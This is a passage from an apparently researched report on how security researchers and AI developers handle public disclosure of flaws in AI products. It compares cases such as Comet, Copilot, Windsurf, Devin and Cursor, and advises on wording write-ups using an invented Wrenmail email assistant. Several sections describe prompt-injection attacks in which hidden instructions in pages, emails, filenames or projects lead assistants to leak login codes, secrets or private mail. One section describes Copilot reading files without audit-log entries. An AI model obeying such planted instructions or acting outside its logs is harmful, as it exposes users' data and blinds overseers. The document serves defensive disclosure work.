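Researchers also learn from how companies have treated other researchers. Fifteen of the 56 hunters said they considered whether a programme was known for being pleasant to work with. Ten of the 24 interviewees said published reports helped them judge programmes, and one read them to see how the company communicated with the researcher. A company that treats one researcher badly in public may therefore lose reports from others it has never dealt with.

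After bad experiences with some researchers, developers make rules that also affect others. Bynario ran into a limit that Apple had introduced because of other people's reports. Stenberg knew that ending curl's bounty would put off some highly skilled researchers as well as the time-wasters, but he thought the project might have to accept that.

But Stenberg is also a counterexample. He had as much reason as anyone to distrust AI-written reports, yet he announced that they had improved within about three months of ending the bounty. When people later urged him to ignore the reports, he answered that this would betray curl's users. Project Zero and the vendors it reports flaws to have also kept working together through years of public arguments, and the vendors fixed most of those flaws on time.

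Some distrust is reasonable given the odds. If 5% of reports are valid, a maintainer who expects each one to be wrong will be right 19 times out of 20. He does harm when he closes a valid report without checking it properly and the researcher who sent it decides to publish the next flaw before reporting it. Valid reports are easier to dismiss by mistake when they describe AI attacks that work only occasionally.

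Neither survey followed the same people over time, so the evidence for this cycle is individual cases and self-reports. Some companies may treat every researcher badly regardless of past experience, and researchers who already distrust companies may be quicker to notice a slight. Bug bounty platforms could use their records to run a better test, checking whether staff reject more valid reports after a run of bogus ones than after a run of good ones. Comparing days with similar workloads would help them avoid mistaking tiredness for distrust.

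## What has happened in public disputes over flaws in AI products?

Several disclosures about AI products in 2025 and 2026 are documented publicly in enough detail to compare when the developer learned of the flaw, how the researcher wrote about the developer, how the developer responded and what it fixed. Most of the dates come from the researchers. Nearly all of these researchers work for companies that sell security products or compete with the developer, so they also had commercial reasons to publish.

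### One browser, two researchers

Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an assistant that can read pages and act on them using any account the user is logged in to. In July 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant, found that Comet's assistant obeyed instructions hidden in web pages. In Brave's demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a discussion page where an attacker has left a comment containing hidden instructions. The assistant follows them, finds a login code in the user's email and posts it where the attacker can read it, which lets the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account.

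According to Chaikin and Sahib in *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Two days later Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix. Brave retested it the next day, found it incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August Brave warned Perplexity that it would publish, and on 13 August the attack no longer seemed to work. After publishing on 20 August, Brave found in further tests that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported the problem again.

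Chaikin and Sahib wrote politely. They presented the flaw as a problem for every AI browser and said they looked forward to "collaborating with Perplexity". Their sharpest remark, that security "cannot be an afterthought", was about the whole industry. They quoted no public reply from Perplexity.

Brave published sooner the next time. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes a related flaw in Comet, which Brave reported to Perplexity on 1 October. The next day Brave told Perplexity that it would publish, and it did so on 21 October. Brave's timeline lists no fix. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, noted that Brave had not made clear whether Perplexity had done anything about the flaw.

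SquareX, a browser security company, had a much angrier exchange with Perplexity in November. It had found that a hidden component of Comet could run commands on the user's computer, which browsers normally prevent. An attacker would first have to break into Perplexity's website or take over one of the browser's built-in extensions. SquareX's researchers demonstrated the danger by loading a fake extension themselves.

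In a press release reproduced in TechIntelPro's *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust*, SquareX warned of "catastrophic third-party risk" and said the question was "not if but when Perplexity will be compromised". SquareX's page about the flaw, *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, ends by promoting the company's product.

Perplexity was just as blunt, dismissing the work as "fake security research" in SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, a Perplexity spokesperson called the report "entirely false" and said it was SquareX's second false report. Yet Perplexity had already switched off the feature, shortly after SquareX published the report.

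SquareX and Perplexity also disagreed about who had ignored whom. SquareX said it had reported the flaw on 4 November and received no answer. Perplexity said SquareX had sent only a link to a Google document that Perplexity's staff could not open, and had not replied when they asked for access. Both could be telling the truth if the request for access never reached the right person. The Zero Day Initiative had a similar misunderstanding with a vendor in 2018.

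Perplexity was right that the demonstration required a person to turn on developer mode and load malicious software. But this does not address SquareX's main concern about how much damage an attacker could do after breaking into Perplexity's own site. The companies also disagreed about whether the browser always asks for consent before it runs such commands. Perplexity said it does, while SquareX said its researchers never saw a request and that three outsiders had repeated the attack.

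By its own account, Perplexity switched off the feature because of the publicity. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, a company spokesperson said the publicity would lead many people to try attacks of their own, and that if even one succeeded, "we've still failed our users". A calmer write-up might have had the same effect, but it might also have attracted less attention.

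Brave may have been treated better than SquareX for reasons other than its politeness. Brave's report reached people who could act on it, and the attack it described only required the victim to ask for a summary. SquareX's attack depended on another break-in, so Perplexity might have disputed it even if SquareX had written more politely. And if Perplexity had already rejected one report from SquareX, relations were probably bad before the press release.

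### Three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger's email could make Copilot leak private information without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, closely resembles the one in the mailbox assistant described earlier.

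Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz, and Willison wrote about the public disclosure on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE, rated it "critical" and thanked Aim Labs. The researchers criticized the design, arguing that an email from outside should not be able to reach privileged data. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw.

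Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, found another Copilot flaw by accident on 4 July 2025. Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log showing which file it had read. Companies rely on audit logs, which record who opened which file, to investigate leaks and meet legal duties.

Korman reported this at once. Microsoft began trying to reproduce the problem on 7 July. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the case as "reproducing". In August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on the 17th, 44 days after his report, and that he could publish from the 18th. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the log that week and found it recorded the files correctly (*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, 2025).

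Even so, Korman was scathing in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. He called the process "a mess" and compared Microsoft's status updates to a pizza delivery tracker that doesn't reflect what is happening in the kitchen. His main complaint was that Microsoft did not plan to tell customers their older logs might be incomplete.

He also objected to Microsoft's refusal to issue a CVE. Microsoft first told him that it issues CVEs when customers need to take action. When he pointed out that its policy was different, an employee replied that he might not "have full visibility" into how the company handled such cases. The employee added that Microsoft rated the flaw "important", below the "critical" level required for a CVE. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) called this reply slightly passive-aggressive.

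Korman was right to question the first explanation, because EchoLeak also required no action from customers and still received a CVE. GCVE's copy of the CVE record labels the flaw as affecting an exclusively hosted service. The second explanation fits both cases. Korman acknowledged in a footnote that the refusal was consistent with Microsoft's policy, but he thought the policy was wrong.

He had the better argument about whether to tell customers. Microsoft could fix future logs by itself, but it could not restore missing entries. A company that had used the log in June to clear an employee of taking files would want to know that some entries might be missing.

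Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, had already mentioned the same gap in a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise online. It was still there when Korman found it eleven months later, and Copilot's behaviour changed within six days of a private report. This case runs against the usual argument that publicity gets flaws fixed. Bargury's talk covered several problems, so the people responsible for the log may never have heard about this one.

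Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reported a similar flaw to Microsoft two weeks after Korman's post. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, was failing to log some important changes, such as an employee removing an agent's login requirement. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) gives a detailed timeline.

Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft again rated it "important". By 5 October, Microsoft had fixed four of the five missing log entries, but in November Datadog found that two of the four were failing again. The companies exchanged test data until March, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog published on 10 March 2026, more than six months after its first report. It had sent Microsoft drafts and thanked the company for "collaborating with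 us", although two of the entries were still unreliable.

Korman's and Datadog's cases are useful to compare because they involved the same developer, similar severity ratings and similar types of flaw, but the write-ups differed greatly in tone. Microsoft's first repairs took 44 and 33 days, respectively. The tone of the write-ups can't explain these times, since each write-up was published after the first repair. Korman's harsh post also did not stop Microsoft from dealing promptly with a similar report from someone else two weeks later, but neither case shows how Microsoft would treat Korman's next report.

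### Coding assistants and unanswered reports

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published 29 posts about AI agents, mostly tools that write code. He had first reported the flaws he found privately. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) that many developers had fixed them quickly, some within days, while others had ignored his reports for months and a few had stopped answering him. He named unresponsive developers partly "to encourage accountability", according to the series website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025).

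The posts listed in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* show some of this variation in developers' responses. According to two of the titles, Amp Code had fixed a flaw, and the posts on Claude Code and GitHub Copilot have CVE numbers. Rehberger presumably reported similar flaws to all these developers in much the same way, so their responses probably differed more because of the developers than because of his wording.

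Windsurf was one of the developers that stopped answering. Rehberger told the company on 30 May 2025 that hidden text in a project could make its coding assistant send a programmer's passwords and other secrets to a stranger. Windsurf acknowledged the report within a few days and then ignored his questions. After nearly three months, he published *Hijacking Windsurf* on Embrace The Red, writing only that the experience "has not been great". He mentioned that the company had recently lost its chief executive and other key staff, and he left out the text that triggered the attack.

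Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, behaved similarly. It acknowledged Rehberger's report of 6 April but did not answer his questions about a fix. He published his findings more than 120 days later in Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* (2025).

Windsurf's silence was probably not a reaction to Rehberger himself. In October 2025, OX Security contacted Windsurf and Cursor, another AI coding tool, about known flaws in the browser software they are built on. Cursor replied, but Windsurf had not by the time OX Security published. Windsurf did respond to another security company, Tenable, about a different prompt injection.

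Cursor was much slower to deal with the flaw described in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026). Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, found that when a user opened a project containing a malicious program on Windows, Cursor could run the program without asking. Mindgard emailed Cursor's security address on 15 December 2025 and got no reply. A month later it asked on LinkedIn for a contact. Cursor's head of security then explained that an automated system had failed, and invited Mindgard to the company's private bounty programme on HackerOne.

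The next day HackerOne closed the report as "Informative" and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the attack and reopened the report. According to Mindgard, Cursor then gave no substantive answer to its questions for almost six months. On 14 July 2026, 211 days after its first email, Mindgard published the full details and temporary defences for users.

Mindgard used far harsher language than Rehberger. It asked whether user safety was "of any concern when billions of dollars are at stake", and suggested that Cursor's sale to SpaceX might have distracted the company. Cursor's silence supports a complaint about its reporting process, but it does not show that the company stayed silent out of greed.

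Mindgard also made its account easier to attack by giving a developer something to dispute other than the flaw. It wrote in one place that Cursor had released more than 197 versions since the report, and in another that the number was more than 70. The test log it printed was from 30 April, eleven weeks before publication. These slips do not make the flaw any less serious, and HackerOne had reproduced it.

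Both researchers had run out of patience, but their write-ups differed in tone and in how much detail they gave. Rehberger's attack was a piece of text that anyone could have copied. Mindgard's was so simple that even a vague description would probably have revealed it, and administrators needed to know what to block.

### When the developer says the behaviour is expected

Developers of ordinary software sometimes respond to a report by saying that the product is working as designed. That answer is harder to assess for an AI product, because the same behaviour can be both a feature and a flaw. People use Comet because it reads pages and acts on them, but Brave found that it would also follow instructions that strangers had put in those pages.

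Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes a typical disagreement. Tenable found that a file's name could contain instructions that Windsurf's assistant would follow, and rated this a medium-severity vulnerability. Windsurf said the problem was "somewhat mitigated" by an existing dialog that asks users, before they work on a folder, whether they trust the people who wrote its files.

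This is a reasonable answer for some flaws. Coding tools routinely run programs that come with a project, so a user who opens a malicious project and clicks "trust" is already in danger. But she may trust a colleague who wrote the project without trusting every file that colleague downloaded. She also has to decide whether to trust the project before the assistant has done anything, when she cannot know what instructions it will receive.

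Perplexity made a similar argument about consent. It said that what SquareX called a hidden interface was "simply how Comet can run MCPs locally", meaning the way the browser connects to tools on the user's own computer. HackerOne first marked Mindgard's report "Informative", which means roughly that the report is interesting but doesn't require a fix.

Microsoft used the argument most precisely, telling Datadog that the fifth missing log entry was "logging as intended" and changing its documentation to match. Datadog had found the gap by comparing Copilot Studio's logs with Microsoft's own list of what they should contain, so correcting the list removed the discrepancy. Customers could now trust the documentation, but they still did not have the log entry they had been promised.

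Disagreements about prompt injection are easier to resolve if both sides separate the injection from its consequences. Since prompt injection has no complete fix, Rehberger argues that developers should limit what an AI assistant can do after an injection. Windsurf's assistant could contact any website without asking the programmer, so it could leak her secrets. He recommended asking for her approval first or limiting the assistant to a list of trusted sites.

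Rehberger found a second way to leak data, through images that Windsurf loaded from untrusted sites. He noted that Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot. Windsurf therefore could not fairly have said that this part of the problem had no solution.

Brave made similar suggestions for browsers. It recommended that they keep the user's request separate from page content, check each planned action against that request, and ask before doing anything sensitive. It also recommended keeping the assistant's more powerful abilities separate from ordinary browsing. A developer might resist some of these measures partly because they make the assistant slower or less convenient, for example by asking for confirmation when the user wanted it to work by itself.

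Some of these developers and platforms changed course without conceding the argument. Perplexity switched off the feature while insisting that the research was fake, and HackerOne reopened Mindgard's report within a day. Other companies may also learn from a dispute. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. That is Brave's view of its own influence, and OpenAI may have developed the same safeguards independently.

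All of these disputes involve data, accounts, records or an attacker running code, which most developers would call security problems. The arguments were about how serious the flaw was, whose job it was to prevent the harm and whether customers should be told. None of the disputes concerns a jailbreak, although more companies' written policies exclude jailbreaks than accept them.

### Did harsh wording make a difference?

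Three of the eight write-ups in the table below, those by SquareX, Korman and Mindgard, are harsh. In two of those cases, the developer had fixed the flaw by publication or soon afterwards. Among the five milder write-ups, only EchoLeak had a complete fix that nobody has publicly questioned. Eight cases are far too few to show that harshness worked better. If tone had no effect, a difference at least this large in favour of the harsh write-ups would still arise by chance about 29% of the time.

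The order of events is a bigger problem for any claim about tone. In seven of the eight cases, the developer had either issued its first fix or stayed silent before the write-up appeared, so the wording could not have caused that response. The main change followed publication only in SquareX's case, and Perplexity attributed that change to the attention.

A company's silence can also make a write-up harsher. Mindgard's angriest passages are about the months without an answer. The blog That Privacy Guy is an even clearer example, though it concerns a privacy complaint and gives only one side. The blogger objected that Anthropic's Claude Desktop program installed components that connect it to web browsers. He wrote that he was sending a formal legal demand because Anthropic had answered neither his post nor his letters, and he published the demand too.

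Other researchers stayed calm when companies did not respond. Rehberger barely criticised Windsurf. The security company VerSprite wrote to the makers of CodeGPT, another coding assistant, by email and on the chat service Discord, and received no acknowledgement. In *Another Day, Another Leak*, VerSprite simply noted that other developers had dealt promptly with similar reports. The tone a researcher takes towards an unresponsive company is therefore partly a choice, and commercial interests may influence it. Datadog sells tools that monitor Microsoft's products, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft.

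Severity could also create a misleading link between tone and repair speed, if serious flaws attract both angrier write-ups and faster repairs. Microsoft's severity ratings clearly affected what it told the public, since EchoLeak received a CVE and the audit-log flaw did not. But more serious flaws were not always fixed faster. EchoLeak, the more serious of the two, took about four months to fix, perhaps because it was harder to repair, while the audit-log flaw took 44 days. Mindgard says Cursor went seven months without fixing a flaw that let attackers run code.

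Cases that ended quietly are mostly missing from this section. When a developer fixes a flaw within days and thanks the researcher, journalists have little to write about, and the researcher may not publish. Rehberger's series is less biased in this way because he wrote about both fixed and unfixed flaws. He also said many developers had responded quickly. The disputes here probably make relations between researchers and AI developers look worse than they usually are.

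The experiment on code review suggests that any damage from harsh wording would show up in the developer's willingness to work with the same person again. These cases include only two repeat encounters, both with Perplexity, and neither shows the effect of tone alone. Brave had been polite in August, but its October timeline still listed no fix after 20 days. Perplexity responded to SquareX's second report with open hostility, but said it had found the first one false as well.

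The table sets out the eight cases, with the dates that the researchers or the press reported.

| Researcher and product | Developer told | Tone of the write-up | Developer's answer | What was fixed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave, Comet | 25 July 2025 | Polite; published 20 August | Acknowledged the report in two days | First fix on 27 July; still incomplete after publication |
| SquareX, Comet | 4 November 2025 | Alarmist; published 19 November | "Fake security research" | Feature switched off shortly after publication |
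| Aim Labs, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Technical; public by 11 June | Thanked the researchers and issued a CVE | Fixed in May |
| Korman, Copilot audit log | 4 July 2025 | Scathing; published 19 August | Told him there would be no CVE or customer notice | Full fix on 17 August |
| Datadog, Copilot Studio | 2 September 2025 | Neutral, with thanks; published 10 March 2026 | Called one of five gaps intended | Four fixed by 5 October; two later became unreliable |
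| Rehberger, Windsurf | 30 May 2025 | Mild; published in August | Acknowledged the report, then silence | No fix at publication |
| Rehberger, Devin | 6 April 2025 | Factual; published in August | Acknowledged the report, then silence | No fix confirmed to him |
| Mindgard, Cursor | 15 December 2025 | Hostile; published 14 July 2026 | Blamed a failed automated system, then silence | No fix at publication, according to Mindgard |

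## How should a public write-up be worded, and when is harsh criticism justified?

Customers read a public write-up to learn whether they are in danger. The developer's engineers may read it while they are still fixing the flaw, and other developers may read it to check their own systems for the same flaw. The experiments on wording tested private messages, so advice about public write-ups rests mainly on practitioners' experience and on judgment.

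### One opening, written twice

Suppose an invented company called Wrenmail sells an email assistant. A researcher sends an email containing malicious instructions to her own test account and asks the assistant to summarise it. In 14 of 20 trials, the assistant follows the instructions and forwards a different, private message to an outside address. After she reports the flaw, Wrenmail makes the assistant ask before it forwards anything, and the attack fails in all 20 new trials.

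She could open her write-up like this:

> Anyone who has spent five minutes with a language model knows better than to let it send mail unsupervised, but apparently nobody told Wrenmail's engineers. In 14 of 20 trials, when we asked their assistant to summarise a stranger's email, it forwarded a different, private message to an address the stranger had chosen. Once we had explained the basics, Wrenmail managed to make the assistant ask its owner before forwarding anything, and the attack failed in all 20 new trials.

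Or like this:

> A stranger could email a Wrenmail user and make the user's assistant forward a private message to any address the stranger chose. The attack worked in 14 of 20 trials when we asked the assistant to summarise that email. Wrenmail has since made the assistant ask the user before forwarding anything, and the attack failed in all 20 of our new trials.

Both openings give the same results, but the plain one is about a quarter shorter and starts with the danger to customers. The condescending one also claims that the engineers didn't know about the risk and needed the researcher to explain it. She can't support either claim. Perhaps the engineers had asked for a confirmation step a year earlier and a manager had refused. Wrenmail could then truthfully deny her claims, and people would argue about its engineers instead of the leak.

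Almost none of the words in the first version are rude by themselves. "Obligingly" and "managed to" are insulting only because of where she put them, so a researcher checking her own draft for rude words might miss them.

### The parts of a write-up

The table shows wording for the Wrenmail case, wording that would annoy the developer without helping anyone, and the basis for preferring the first.

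| Part | Useful wording | Needlessly provoking wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Wrenmail's assistant could forward private mail to strangers" | "Wrenmail hands your inbox to anyone who asks" | Judgment |
| Summary | The plain opening | The condescending opening | Experiments with private notices, for stating the harm; experience, for brevity |
| Who is affected | "Customers who let the assistant forward mail before 20 April. We don't know how many." | "Every Wrenmail user" | Judgment |
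| Severity | "The attacker needs only an email address, but the owner must ask for a summary." | "Catastrophic" | Practitioners' experience |
| Success rate | "14 of 20 trials (70%, 95% interval 48% to 85%)" | "Trivially broken" | Statistical simulations |
| Versions tested | "Web version, default settings, 3 March" | "All versions, as far as anyone can tell" | Practitioners' experience |
| Timeline | "5 March: we sent full details. 9 March: Wrenmail confirmed receipt." | "Four days later, Wrenmail finally woke up." | Practitioners' experience |
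| Developer's reply | Wrenmail's own words, with the date | "Wrenmail tried to spin this" | Practitioners' experience |
| What users can do | "Check your sent folder for messages to addresses you don't know." | "Delete your account while you still can." | Practitioners' experience |
| What was withheld | "We left out the hostile email because it might work on other assistants." | "We could have published far worse." | Judgment |

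Stenberg writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that anyone who can't explain the problem and its consequences in a few sentences doesn't yet understand it well enough to report it. HalfElf's *Why We Hate Your Security Reports*, a complaint by someone who handles many reports, says the main fault is failing to explain why a problem matters. Both pieces are about private reports, but customers reading a public write-up need that explanation even more than engineers do. In the experiments with website owners, describing a concrete consequence also led to more repairs.

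People disagree about how to rate severity. Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. The curl team refuses to use it, calling it a broken system in its vulnerability disclosure policy, and instead rates flaws as low, medium, high or critical. A researcher can avoid much of this argument by stating what the attacker needs, what the victim has to do and what the attacker gains. If the developer's rating differs from hers, she can publish both.

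A jailbreak may endanger people other than the product's users. Academics told Longpre and colleagues that reports should distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. A write-up about a model that helps with fraud should therefore say who the likely victims are, instead of warning customers about a danger they don't face.

"Version" also means more for an AI product than for most software. The same model may run in several modes, and developers told Longpre and colleagues they also wanted to know the user's location, since local laws can matter. The Wrenmail researcher probably can't see which model the assistant uses. She should say so and give the date of her tests, because Wrenmail could change the model at any time without notice.

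The timeline should give separate dates for when the researcher first asked for a contact and when she sent the details. Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners explains in *A security researcher has made contact. What do I do?* (2019) that his first email usually describes only the consequences of a flaw and asks where to send the rest. If a researcher measures the developer's response time from that email, the developer may fairly object that they couldn't have started a repair without the details. The timeline should also include the researcher's own delays. A write-up that lists the developer's two weeks of silence but omits her three weeks of holiday will look dishonest if the developer publishes the emails.

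CERT/CC notes that exchanging drafts before publication lets both sides correct mistakes and check that credit is given correctly. The researcher still decides what to publish, and can correct facts, note any disagreement and refuse to remove an accurate date.

CERT/CC also says that disclosure is meant to get somebody to act, and that it fails if readers don't have enough detail to do so. Wrenmail's customers need the dates between which the assistant could have forwarded their mail, but not the hostile email itself. Beyond that, how much technical detail to give depends on the flaw. If a flaw produces child sexual abuse material, the write-up should never include that output. Longpre and colleagues warn that merely possessing or submitting it may be a crime, even as proof.

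### What 14 out of 20 means

Twenty trials give only an estimate of the attack's true success rate. Another 20 might produce 12 successes or 16. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

The usual textbook method takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results where they knew the true rate. With 100 trials, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

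(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives 48% to 85%. The table compares the two methods for that result and three others.

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% |
| 140 of 200 | 64% to 76% | 63% to 76% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |

The last row applies to Wrenmail's repair. After 20 failures in a row, the attack might still work about one time in six, so the researcher should report the 20 failures, and neither the researcher nor the company should announce that the flaw is gone.

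The interval also assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. If she tried four different hostile emails five times each, and one email worked far better than the others, the 20 trials would give her less information than the formula assumes. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring such clusters makes intervals too narrow. In that case, she should report each email's result separately.

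Readers would probably take "trivially broken" to mean that the attack always works, that anyone can do it and that it does great damage. The researcher has measured only how often it works, and it failed in six of her trials. If the attack takes no skill, she can say that she wrote the hostile email in ten minutes without special tools. That is a stronger criticism than "trivially" because Wrenmail can check it.

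The number of successes also matters for getting the report accepted. Fourteen successes in 20 attempts is above OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injections, but the confidence interval extends down to 48%. With fifteen successes, the interval would be 53% to 89%, entirely above the threshold.

Even an exact rate can mislead when people compare products. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things. They ask researchers to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they sampled and under what conditions they tested. All six work at Microsoft, which sells AI products and has an interest in fair comparisons, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

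One of their concerns is how researchers combine repeated attempts. If an attack works 70% of the time, counting a success whenever at least one of three independent attempts works raises the rate to about 97%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw 70% for Wrenmail and 97% for a competitor might wrongly conclude that Wrenmail was safer.

Chance can mislead readers too. Suppose the same attack works in 14 of 20 trials on Wrenmail and 10 of 20 on a competitor's assistant. Even if the two were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time, so the researcher has no good reason to call Wrenmail the worse product.

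### The case for harsh criticism

Some researchers would consider the plain opening too kind. Users need a warning, and a customer who skims a calm notice may assume the problem is minor. Anger attracts attention, which sometimes gets a company to act. Perplexity said publicity led it to switch off the browser feature that SquareX had attacked.

Polite private reports also get ignored. Poor communication was the main reason researchers gave NTIA's Awareness and Adoption Working Group for departing from coordinated disclosure. A researcher whose polite emails have repeatedly gone unanswered has little reason to expect a reply to another.

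Another argument for harsh criticism is that it puts pressure on the vendor. The security consultancy IOActive wrote in a 2015 post, which appears alongside its *10 Laws of Disclosure* (2020), that it publishes as a last resort when a vendor doesn't respond, because "letting people know can force the vendor" to deal with the flaw. This supports publishing the flaw more than blaming the vendor. The argument for blame also depends on the claim that readers will otherwise see an unfixed flaw as bad luck, when the company chose not to fix it.

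Calls for civility can also protect the powerful. A large company employs people to write measured statements and lawyers to check them. A lone researcher who has waited six months for the company to act may write angrily, perhaps in her second language. If readers judge the two by tone, the company can ignore a flaw for all that time and still seem more reasonable. It can also complain about her tone to avoid discussing what it did.

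The people who advise on tone have interests too. Melanie Ensign founded Discernible, a consultancy for security and privacy communications. According to USENIX's *Melanie Ensign*, she managed such communications for Facebook, Uber and AT&T, and now counsels executives and technical teams. Such a firm benefits if companies believe that wording decides how a dispute ends, and companies that receive flaw reports benefit if researchers write gently. Ensign also runs the press department of the DEF CON hacker conference, so she works with both researchers and the companies they criticise.

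None of this makes a communications firm's advice wrong. Advice that goes against its clients' interests, such as telling a company to admit a mistake, deserves more weight than advice that researchers be gentler. A researcher can also test any suggestion by asking what information customers would lose. They would lose nothing if she deleted "apparently nobody told Wrenmail's engineers", but if she deleted the date on which Wrenmail learned of the flaw, they could no longer tell how long the company left them exposed.

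Advice from the researchers' side warrants the same suspicion, because IOActive and Pen Test Partners sell security testing and benefit when companies treat researchers well and let them publish.

### When facts and dates are enough

A dated record can put pressure on a company without contempt, which is the best answer to the argument for harshness. A researcher could write, "We contacted Wrenmail on 5 March, 19 March, 2 April and 20 April and received no reply." Any customer can see that Wrenmail is at fault, journalists can ask about each date, and the company can't change the subject to the researcher's tone.

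If a company doesn't respond or fix a flaw, SRLabs advises the researcher to keep to her proposed timeline, bring in a coordinator to mediate and report to the national CERT. She can then publish a proof of concept to drive change and, as a last resort, disclose the flaw in full, but without exploit code. She can increase the pressure on the company at each step without insulting it. For Wrenmail, the proof of concept could be a screen recording of the leak, as long as the text of the hostile email isn't legible.

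This answer fails in some cases. Dates put no pressure on a company if hardly anybody reads them, and an unknown researcher may have no audience. An angry post might reach more people, but a journalist or a coordinator might also help her. Dates also won't persuade a company to act if it loses nothing when its customers are harmed. Insults probably won't either, and a complaint to a regulator may be more useful.

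Neutral wording can also be inaccurate. Suppose Wrenmail told the researcher on 9 March that strangers had already obtained customers' mail, then told customers on 12 March that no data had left their accounts. Calling this "a difference in communication" would be wrong. "Wrenmail misled its customers" is harsh but accurate. "Wrenmail lied" would go beyond the evidence, because whoever wrote to the customers may not have known what the security team knew.

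A write-up should be equally direct about a legal threat against a researcher. Other researchers need to know about the threat before they test the product, and softening the account would put them at risk.

Harsh criticism is justified when the company's conduct was bad, readers can check the record and the company has had a chance to answer. A serious flaw is not enough by itself, since competent engineers also make serious mistakes. Criticising a volunteer who maintains a free project at weekends should require stronger justification than criticising a company with a large security team, because the volunteer never promised anyone a quick response.

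### Criticising a decision, a product or a person

A researcher can be as blunt about a product's flaws as the evidence allows. If she writes "The assistant forwards mail without asking its owner", she can demonstrate the flaw and the engineers can repair it. Calling a dangerous design "suboptimal" would give readers less information.

A researcher who writes "Wrenmail knew about the leak for 40 days before it told customers" is criticising a decision. She needs dated messages to support the claim, and she should print the company's reason if it gave one. Wrenmail may have waited because an early notice would have shown attackers what to try. Readers should be able to judge that reason for themselves, even if they decide it was a bad one.

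"Wrenmail's engineers don't understand security" criticises people. An outsider rarely knows who made a decision or what they had been told, and the engineers who read the post may be the ones who argued for fixing the flaw. Judging by the experiment on code review, such remarks are also the most likely to make them unwilling to help the researcher. If a named executive makes a false public statement, she can quote it and show why it is false without guessing at the executive's intelligence or motives.

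Criticizing a decision is often more damaging than criticizing the people who made it, because a company can dismiss a charge of incompetence but has to explain a specific choice, such as waiting 40 days.

### How a developer should answer

Developers often have more influence than researchers over how a disclosure ends. IOActive said it approached two companies in the same way in 2015 and got opposite results. CyberLock's lawyers threatened IOActive under US copyright law, while Lenovo worked with its researchers and praised them publicly. Munro describes a similar contrast. Siemens acknowledged a report quickly, kept in touch, asked for more time, informed its customers and gave credit. The camera maker FLIR responded slowly and then issued an incorrect press statement. Both accounts come from the researchers, who naturally thought their own approach was fine.

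The first public statement can be short. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that when attackers are already using a flaw, just saying that the developer is working on it helps the people who run the product adjust their response. In *Engaging with Security Researchers*, Beardsley and Larson advise organisations to admit they know about a problem before they have all the details, without being dismissive, making excuses or blaming the victims. Both work at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which coordinates disclosures for the federal government.

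Munro says the company's fuller statement should explain what it has done to protect customers and prevent similar flaws, and should thank the researcher by name. It should not play down the flaw to protect the brand or say that the company takes security seriously. Sucuri (2015), a website security company, also tells developers to give the severity and, if possible, a timeline.

Wrenmail could write:

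> Until 20 April, a stranger's email could make our assistant forward one of your messages without asking you. Ana Ruiz found this flaw and reported it to us on 5 March. The assistant now asks before it forwards anything. Ruiz's attack worked in 14 of 20 trials with our default settings. In our own tests with the strict filter on, it worked in 3 of 50. We are checking our records and will write by 15 May to every customer whose mail may have left their account.

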